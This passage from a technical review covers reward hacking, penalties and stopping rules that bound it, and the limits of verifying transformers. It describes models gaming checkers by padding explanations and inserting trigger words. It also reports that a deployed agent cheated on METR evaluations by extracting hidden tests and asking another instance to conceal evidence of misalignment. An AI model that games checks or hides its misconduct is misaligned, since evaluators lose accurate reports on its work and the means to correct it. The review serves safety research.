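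The bound is useless if $q$ is as small as the base cost. With $q=0.001$ in the boat example, the bound guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 1, which was already known. The bound also grows quickly if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Over 100 decisions with $q=0.01$, a particular run could become up to $100^{100}$ times as likely. To avoid this, the agent has to rank whole runs, as in the example.

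This guarantee assumes that the base distribution is nearly harmless. Sampling can support that assumption, but the factor of $1/q$ means that this takes many more runs. If designers want an expected cost of at most 0.001 with $q=0.01$, the base cost must be at most 0.00001, and showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Performance is also limited, because a quantilizer can't pick a strategy that is absent from the base distribution and will seldom pick a rare one. To choose reliably from the best millionth of races played by humans, it would need $q=0.000001$, and its expected cost could then be a million times the base cost.

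### A bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues measure a policy's distance from trusted behaviour over everything the policy does. The only fact about the proxy that their theorem requires is its correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits.

To see how it works, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts,

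$$\text{proxy} = r\cdot\text{true reward} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\cdot W,$$

where $W$ is everything in the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise its average proxy reward by raising the true reward or by raising $W$, and raising only $W$ would be a hack. But the average of $W$ can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. If $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ are the changes in the average rescaled rewards, it follows that

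$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the visit count, scaled to sum to 1. With $r=0.6$, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 1.21 improves the true reward by at least $(1-0.88)/0.6=0.2$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound for the same proxy gain is $-1$, so the policy may have become worse.

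The $\chi^2$ divergence grows very quickly when a policy takes up behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If a behaviour accounts for 0.1 percent of the base policy's visits and 10 percent of the new policy's, $\chi^2$ is about 9.8, while the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in training language models, is only about 0.37. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

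The bound guarantees an improvement only when the correlation is high. For example, a quantilizer that chooses a single action from the top 1 percent has a divergence of 99. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer raises the average proxy score by about 2.7 standard deviations, and the correlation must be above 0.96 for the theorem to guarantee an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a method they call Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). A separate network estimates the $\chi^2$ divergence by learning to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's.

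Penalising changes in which states a policy visits differs from the more common approach of penalising changes in its choice of actions. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single reply, but they can differ when it acts over many turns.

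### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including traffic and insulin. In the third, a policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. In the fourth, a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth trains a language model on a small reward model and uses a larger one as the true reward. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

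| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
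| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The policy did worse than the base policy in all five environments when trained without a penalty, and better in all five with the $\chi^2$ penalty on visits. In the traffic and insulin environments, its improvement over the base policy was about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic environment it was only 11 percent, which shows how much performance a policy can lose by staying close to a mediocre base policy.

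These are best-case results, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. The theorem gives the right strength only if $r$ is known, and no proof establishes $r$. Designers could estimate $r$ by asking people to rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is easier than writing down the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. For a given policy, they can calculate this worst case exactly. In the same rescaled units, it gives

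$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

With $r=0.6$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.21, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.23, slightly more than the 0.2 from the earlier bound. But if the proxy has risen, both bounds are positive under the same condition, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$. The newer bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it rules out hacking only for policies where the older one already did.

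Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's network for estimating the divergence got too little training, and that some ORPO policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never does, where the theorem doesn't apply. Training this network longer greatly reduced such visits. Policies that combined the longer training with Liu and colleagues' own objective had the best worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case figures exclude runs with such visits, and a new exploit is most likely in these runs.

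They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They trained with several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. This avoids using the true reward, but a policy doing well under the assumption $r=0.9$ is not evidence that the correlation is 0.9. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Designers can use its worst-case weights to see which parts of the reward are easiest to exploit. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the list.

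### Stopping early

Training can also stop before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of visit counts, in which each reward is a direction and training moves a point through a polytope. They assume that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, after removing any part of the rewards that adds the same amount to every policy's return.

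At first, training can move in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along the face, at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. The true reward could lie up to $\theta$ from the proxy, on the side away from the path, so its angle to the path could be as large as $\varphi+\theta$. If $\varphi+\theta$ is at most 90 degrees, the step can't lower the true return. Beyond 90 degrees, the step lowers the return for at least one reward that the designer hasn't ruled out.

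The designer can calculate $\varphi$ from the proxy alone, because the proxy return rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path turns away. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert d_{i+1}-d_i\rVert}<g\,\sin\theta,$$

where $d_i$ is the vector of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$ and $g$ is the rate of increase straight in the proxy's direction. With $\theta=10$ degrees, training can continue until the rate has fallen to 17 percent of $g$. With 30 degrees it has to stop at 50 percent, and with 60 degrees at 87 percent.

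Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in their small random environments, where the true return had sometimes risen and then fallen. Early stopping prevented this fall in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. The rule stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small.

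The unproved premise is the bound on $\theta$. In the experiments, it could be calculated because both rewards were generated. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. The angle may also be harder to estimate than Laidlaw's correlation, because a badly wrong reward in a state that the base policy never visits can make $\theta$ large without changing $r$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ with expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

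### Repairing the reward

All the methods so far leave the reward unchanged, but Singha reduces it where several value estimates or human raters disagree, and reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds. Singha proves that training with the reduced reward converges, but not that it stops hacking. The method assumes that the reward's error is small wherever the uncertainty is small. CoastRunners breaks this assumption because the points for hitting a target are exact, and after thousands of laps the value estimates would probably agree on what circling earns.

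People can spot such an error by comparing the circling boat with one that finishes the race. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds a method on these comparisons, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a proxy that a person wrote and a reference policy, and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
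3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Train a network to output a correction, which is added to the original proxy so that the total agrees with the answers.

Many corrections to the reward would fit the same answers. If a person prefers the finishing boat, the network could raise the reward for finishing or lower it for circling. The method favours lowering rewards, on the grounds that most known hacks come from rewards that are too high somewhere. It also discourages corrections to runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases weaken during training, so the method can still correct a reward that is too low.

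The paper proves that, under its assumptions, if a round of training produces the same policy as the round before, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so by that reward none of its runs contains a mistake, and no reference run can rank above them. People have already compared the policy's runs with the reference runs, and the corrected reward agrees with their answers, so no reference run can rank above the policy's runs in their judgement either.

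The paper's claim of unhackability on these two policies follows from this result. Doing at least as well as the reference policy is easy if that policy is poor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. People must compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, without error, and judge each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. Training must also find an optimal policy each time. The paper states that this theory covers its experiments, but they used simulated answers with random errors, which the theorem excludes. The theorem therefore does not apply to the experiments, although their results are still evidence that the method works.

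The results are encouraging evidence. In traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments like those above, the repaired rewards led to policies that outperformed the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative, including penalties like Laidlaw's, even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. The main drawback is that the comparisons would be expensive to collect from experts.

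The paper also tested training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic environments, the policies performed as well as before or better. In the insulin environment, the true return eventually fell, so the repaired reward was not safe to optimise without limit.

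## Training experiments against imperfect checkers

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had already studied how reward hacking begins, using traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for these four environments. Some proxies gave one goal too little weight, others replaced a goal with a different measure, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge. The researchers then trained networks whose parameter counts differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, and for four of those five the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size.

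One of the sharp drops occurred in the on-ramp task, where small networks let the car merge and only larger ones blocked it. Pan and colleagues chose a policy with one hidden layer of four neurons as a trusted example for this task. A tool could easily verify a network of that size, but the proof wouldn't cover the larger networks.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most tasks, both early in training and at the end, including tasks where hacking lowered the true reward. A designer who measured the correlation early on could have concluded that the proxy was fine. Longer training could also lower the true reward. Under one Riverraid proxy, which isn't among the five and penalised jerky movement too little, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

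Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report had at least one task where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

### A task with an exactly computable true reward

More recent experiments train language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

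$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that step.

Usually nobody can compute the true reward of each answer, so nobody can measure the checker's error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem with a task small enough for a program to cover every case. A list of access rules, called a gate, allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations. The model has to explain which features led to the decision.

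A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. By going through the combinations, a program can find every minimal reason for a decision. The true reward then depends on precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall $R$, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites:

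$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for long texts and for stating the wrong decision.

The experiment degraded this reward in seven ways. One of the resulting checkers, the sufficiency proxy, lets the uncited features vary and measures how often the decision stays the same. An explanation that cites all ten features leaves nothing to vary, so it always gets the maximum score. This is provable from the checker's definition before training starts. Late in training, a model with this reward cited eight features to explain why the gate had blocked an intern's email, although only three mattered. The explanation's precision was $3/8$ and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the checker gave it 1.00.

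### Auditing the checkers and training on them

The paper also compared each checker with the exact reward on prepared texts, including faithful, partial and padded explanations. Selection error is the probability that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two texts with different true rewards. Tied scores count as half an error.

For example, suppose a decision has one minimal reason, with four features. An exact explanation cites only those four and has a true reward of 1, a partial one cites two of them and has 0.67, and a padded one cites all ten features and has 0.57. Suppose the sufficiency proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 1. It correctly ranks the exact explanation above the partial one, ties the exact and padded ones, and wrongly ranks the padded one above the partial one, so the selection error is $(0+0.5+1)/3=0.5$. On average, the proxy's score is about $0.19$ higher than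 the true reward. A checker is optimistic if this average gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a true reward of 0.731 after supervised training on sample explanations. It then trained for 150 steps against each checker. The last column of the table gives its true reward on 96 requests to gates it had never trained on, with two values where there were two training runs.

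| Checker | What it rewards | Selection error | Average gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Citing features that fix the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Citing a whole minimal reason, with no penalty for extras | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
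| 5% noise | The true reward, after flipping each feature between cited and uncited with this probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | The same | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | The same | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse groups | The true reward, with some similar features treated as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | The true reward for a gate with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
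| Language model judge | The true reward, with another model identifying the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. With the sufficiency proxy, the reported score reached 0.940 in one run while the true reward fell to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding. The recall-only checker, which also ignores irrelevant citations, led to the same hack.

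The outcome-only checker failed in a different way. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group got full marks, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The reported score was a perfect 1.000 even though the explanations weren't improving.

Checkers that mostly kept the right ranking did little harm, even if their scores were wrong. Deleting one important rule from a sample gate changed 10 percent of its decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042.

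The paper concludes that optimistic checkers do about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but this holds only when the error is weighted by the share of steps that gave a learning signal. Without the weighting, 15 percent noise reduced true reward about as much as the sufficiency proxy did. An engineer would probably notice the noise sooner, because the noisy checker's scores were low, while the sufficiency proxy's were nearly perfect. The selection errors in the table come from an audit done after these training runs, so the formula describes the runs but did not predict them.

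### What replicated

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten main replication runs, training on the sufficiency proxy led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and in seven of them the difference was more than two standard errors. In an additional 300-step run, Phi showed no measurable loss in true reward, although it kept adding citations.

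The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original experiment but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten replication runs. For one of these runs, the formula from the original experiment predicted a loss of 0.311, and the actual loss was 0.084. Tests ruled out three explanations, including the number of trained parameters, but the cause remains unknown. The difference between optimism and noise was clearer in the replication. In two matched pairs of runs, the loss was 0.083 and 0.093 with the sufficiency proxy, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 with 15 percent noise.

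A more capable starting model could make the hack worse. Phi's loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 after longer supervised training, which fits what Pan and colleagues found for larger networks. But longer supervised training made no clear difference for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers also tested the original models on five real access policies. The model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature and still had the highest average $F_1$, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. The differences are within the margin of error, but $F_1$, the main part of the experiment's true reward, didn't reveal the padding here. The reward is "exact" because a program can compute it without error, but it may still differ from what a reader wants from an explanation.

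### Auditing a checker for continuous control

Enumeration worked here because each of the ten features has only a few values. A robot with ten sensors, each rounded to 100 levels, has $10^{20}$ combinations of readings, and the rounding would hide anything that happens between levels. For larger gates, the paper also gives a logical method that avoids enumeration, but it relies on a written list of rules, which a physical environment doesn't have.

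Engineers could still estimate a checker's selection error for continuous control by asking people to compare pairs of sampled runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 independent pairs would give an estimate within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence. But the estimate won't reflect an exploit that none of the sampled runs uses. The audit of the access rules had a similar limit, since it could detect the padding problem only because someone had included padded texts.

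### When noisy checkers do little harm

Some experiments suggest that engineers needn't worry much about errors in a checker. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the checker. Training on correct test results raised its score from 0.487 to about 0.89. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with probability $p$. The score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training on correct results when $p$ was up to 20 percent, and within about two points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent.

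These differences are smaller than the margin of error. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Despite their paper's title, Plesner and colleagues don't claim that training can tolerate a particular level of noise in general.

The mathematics explains why this kind of noise does so little damage. Reversing every result in a group changes each advantage from $A$ to $-A$, so the average advantage is

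$$(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A.$$

At 20 percent noise this is $0.6A$, which is weaker but still points in the right direction. At 50 percent it is zero.

The same reasoning applies to other random errors. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer contains. A policy that is right with probability $q$ then earns an average reward of

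$$q(1-b)+(1-q)a=a+(1-a-b)\,q.$$

If $a+b$ is below 1, this rises with $q$, so the noisy reward ranks policies as the true reward does and is unhackable in Skalse's sense. The noise can slow learning, but no policy can gain by exploiting it.

Suppose a checker judges answers correctly except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word. A policy that always writes the word earns 1 even if all its answers are wrong, while a policy that never writes it and is right 90 percent of the time earns 0.9. If the model initially writes the word in one answer out of 1,000, the checker's error rate on those initial answers is at most 0.1 percent, so its average accuracy would look excellent.

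Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of checker errors by training two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid the mark. But a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one made learning stall. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass.

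Accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" also made learning stall, and the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. When the checker accepted any answer with "python", the true reward fell to almost zero, and the model wrote what looked like Python code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern caused a collapse while another, with a strictly higher error rate, only made learning stall. An engineer therefore has to know which wrong answers the checker accepts and what else a model will start doing to produce them.

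These results are consistent with those of Plesner and colleagues, who drew new random errors each time and say they did not model a checker's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the scores from the judge rose. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to exploit systematic errors, but there was only one run per judge, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

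Random noise can still do serious harm if the training method is unstable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, an earlier training recipe did not limit the size of each update, and 15 percent noise reduced the true reward to 0.083. One run with that recipe ended at 0.401 even when trained on the exact reward, so the noise was not the only problem.

### Test suites and proof contracts

The errors of a fixed test suite are systematic, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Plesner and colleagues used programming problems with three tests each, so a program with three "if" statements that return the expected outputs would pass all the tests without solving the problem.

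*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for models to fix. In 28.5 percent of the tasks, the tests accepted an incorrect patch. Zhang, also cited there, found that inspecting test suites before training predicted how much reward went to wrong programs. Ray searched for bugs in checkers by fuzzing, the technique that MDPFuzz applies to agents. These audits are worth doing before training, but a high rate of accepted errors doesn't prove that a model will learn to exploit them, because it may never produce the wrong patches that the tests would accept.

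Weak contracts cause systematic errors too. Tan's program for Cowbell Packing returns zero, and Dafny would accept it every time. SpecRL's rule against empty contracts wouldn't prevent this, because the Cowbell Packing contract does require the result to be at least zero.

Robot developers face the same problem when a model writes the constraints. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, in which a model turns a task into constraints on the robot's movements. Code-as-Monitor tests whether the generated code runs, but neither system checks whether the constraints match what the task requires.

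### Checkers for robots

Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 checkers for robot policies. They found that the fewer resources a checker needs and the more often a robot can use it, the less its score shows about whether the robot did the task.

In simulation, the usual checker is a goal predicate, a true-or-false test on the final state. A predicate that checks only whether a cup is on the shelf would accept a run in which the robot broke the cup on the way. Wan and colleagues report that researchers have shown language models learning to satisfy a checker without doing the task, but have not yet shown robot policies doing so.

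SimpleVLA-RL trains a robot policy with the simulator's success check as its only reward, and achieves nearly perfect results after starting from a single demonstration per task. If the benchmark measures success with the same check, a policy that fools the check will also score high, so a high score is weak evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking.

A real robot can only estimate where objects are, so engineers often use a trained model to judge its performance from video. In their survey, Wan and colleagues describe a study in which leading models made mistakes that people easily avoided, such as calling a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. In another study, a checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and model-generated video. All the accuracy figures in the survey come from runs that nobody had optimised to fool the checker. No shared benchmark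 measures how easily a policy can exploit these checkers.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because once a policy trains against the checker, its runs are no longer exchangeable with those used to measure the checker's errors. Training may even favour the runs that the checker scores too highly.

Wan and colleagues propose nine measurements that developers should publish with a checker. One tests how much of an improvement is real by having a panel of other checkers score the policy before and after training. If the training checker's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the panel's from 0.5 to 0.6, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's scores. This works only if the panel doesn't share the training checker's blind spots, which is hard to ensure if all the checkers were trained on similar data. Another measurement involves deliberately searching for failed runs that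 the checker accepts and counting them. According to Wan and colleagues, nobody in robotics has yet run such a search against a learned checker.

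## Deployed agents and proposals for guaranteed safety

Outside robotics, testers have already caught deployed agents gaming the checks on their work. The research organisation METR estimates an agent's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the agent completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the estimate depended heavily on how it scored cheating: about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it left out the cheating attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

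METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. This is reward hacking with the test score as the proxy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the testers drop those four tasks. Dropping tasks also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval around the 71 hours ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

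### What observed cheating can show

One confirmed case proves that an agent can cheat in one set-up, but it is little evidence of how often the agent cheats elsewhere. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. Testers may miss some cheating, and users' tasks are not a random sample of METR's.

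The cause is even harder to establish. Training against exploitable checkers may have reinforced the behaviour, or the model may have misread what a task allowed, and a record of the run could fit either explanation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

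METR finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But a future drop in detected cheating could mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR concludes that pre-release tests can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

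### Why the proof methods don't reach these agents

A proof would cover the runs that testers never see, but no current method can supply one for an agent like this. Language models are far larger than the networks that verification tools can handle, and their attention layers add to the difficulty. Linear programming can handle each path of a ReLU network, but an attention layer contains many products of quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, a tool that tracks only ranges computes a range of $[-1,1]$ for $x\cdot x$, although the true range is $[0,1]$.

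Researchers have built tools that bound the outputs of attention layers, but these usually prove only local properties. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for instance, checks whether small changes to one given input can change a transformer's behaviour. Such a proof covers little of what an agent does over several hours, because its memory keeps filling with new text.

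Even faster verification tools would need a model of the agent's environment. An agent that can run commands and use the internet can affect any machine it can reach, and nobody has a mathematical description of all those machines and their users. Without such a model, an engineer can't state a closed-loop property precisely enough to prove it.

### Proofs that cover every input of a transformer

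Some researchers have proved facts about a transformer's behavior across all its inputs by working out how the network computes its answers. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention layer and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters.

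There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is correct on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers each, it is also correct on the sequences that combine them. Checking only the simple sequences takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. Even shorter proofs, which take about $2^{21}$ operations,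 guarantee around 70 percent at best, and some versions guarantee almost nothing.

A guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy still allows errors on nearly 790,000 inputs. This may be acceptable for finding the largest number, but a rare exploit could easily be among those inputs.

The main obstacle to short proofs about larger networks is that approximation errors compound. A short proof replaces parts of the network with approximations and has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error can therefore grow exponentially, as in reachability analysis over many time steps. If each layer adds an error of at most 0.01 and can double the earlier errors, the bound after 24 layers is about 168,000, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

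The method has worked on other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn the rule of a mathematical group, such as the rule for combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. It proved a meaningful accuracy bound for most of the trained networks. In one example, a proof based on one explanation of how the network works guaranteed 100 percent accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0 percent.

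Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, give an algorithm that can prove a transformer's output stays the same whatever text, up to a chosen length, follows a fixed string. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. Such a proof could show that a language model judge is useless, because a judge that ignored everything after its instructions would give every answer the same score.

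### What larger models give up

At larger sizes, researchers have had to weaken the claim or change the network. Until recently, a person had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single set of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the errors were too large for a meaningful bound on the whole model.

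*BlockCert* (2025) bounds how far the output of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, can differ from that of a version reassembled from extracted blocks. A proof assistant checked the theorem that adds up the blocks' errors, but the errors themselves were measured on sample prompts. The paper states that it offers no guarantee for all inputs.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) altered a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 by removing its normalisation layers, replacing some attention heads with short programs and adjusting the weights that read out the programs' results. He then proved that a small circuit in the altered model chooses the correct closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. Running the circuit on each prompt would also have shown this, but the proof further shows that the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each value that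 the circuit passes to its last step. A solver found a counterexample outside those prompts.

Somani's earlier attempts, on a model with about 8,000 parameters, show a risk of building a verified part into a network. After he inserted a program and retrained the model, it gave the right answers again, but by a route that bypassed the program. A proof about the program would have been correct but irrelevant to how the model produced its answers. For the larger model, he therefore froze all the other weights so that training could not create a new bypass.

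Designers can also restrict the architecture from the start. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose learned computation can be converted into readable Python code. Perfect accuracy on sampled tests did not guarantee that such a program was correct. In a counting task, adding training examples with larger counts produced programs that were correct on every input in the checked domain, but the computation required for checking kept that domain small.

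Of these results, the only ones that cover all inputs, or all continuations of a fixed string, for an ordinary trained transformer are for transformers with a single layer. Someone may have proved more about a larger transformer, but even tiny networks are hard to understand. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain a model's behaviour from its weights. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

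ARC no longer insists on worst-case proofs. It looks for estimates, derived from a network's structure, that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network with 10 parameters, a handful of operations was enough to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, while measuring it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. ARC would regard matching sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough. If the approach worked at scale, it could estimate the probability of a hack too rare for tests to find, but it would not prove that the probability is zero.

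### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

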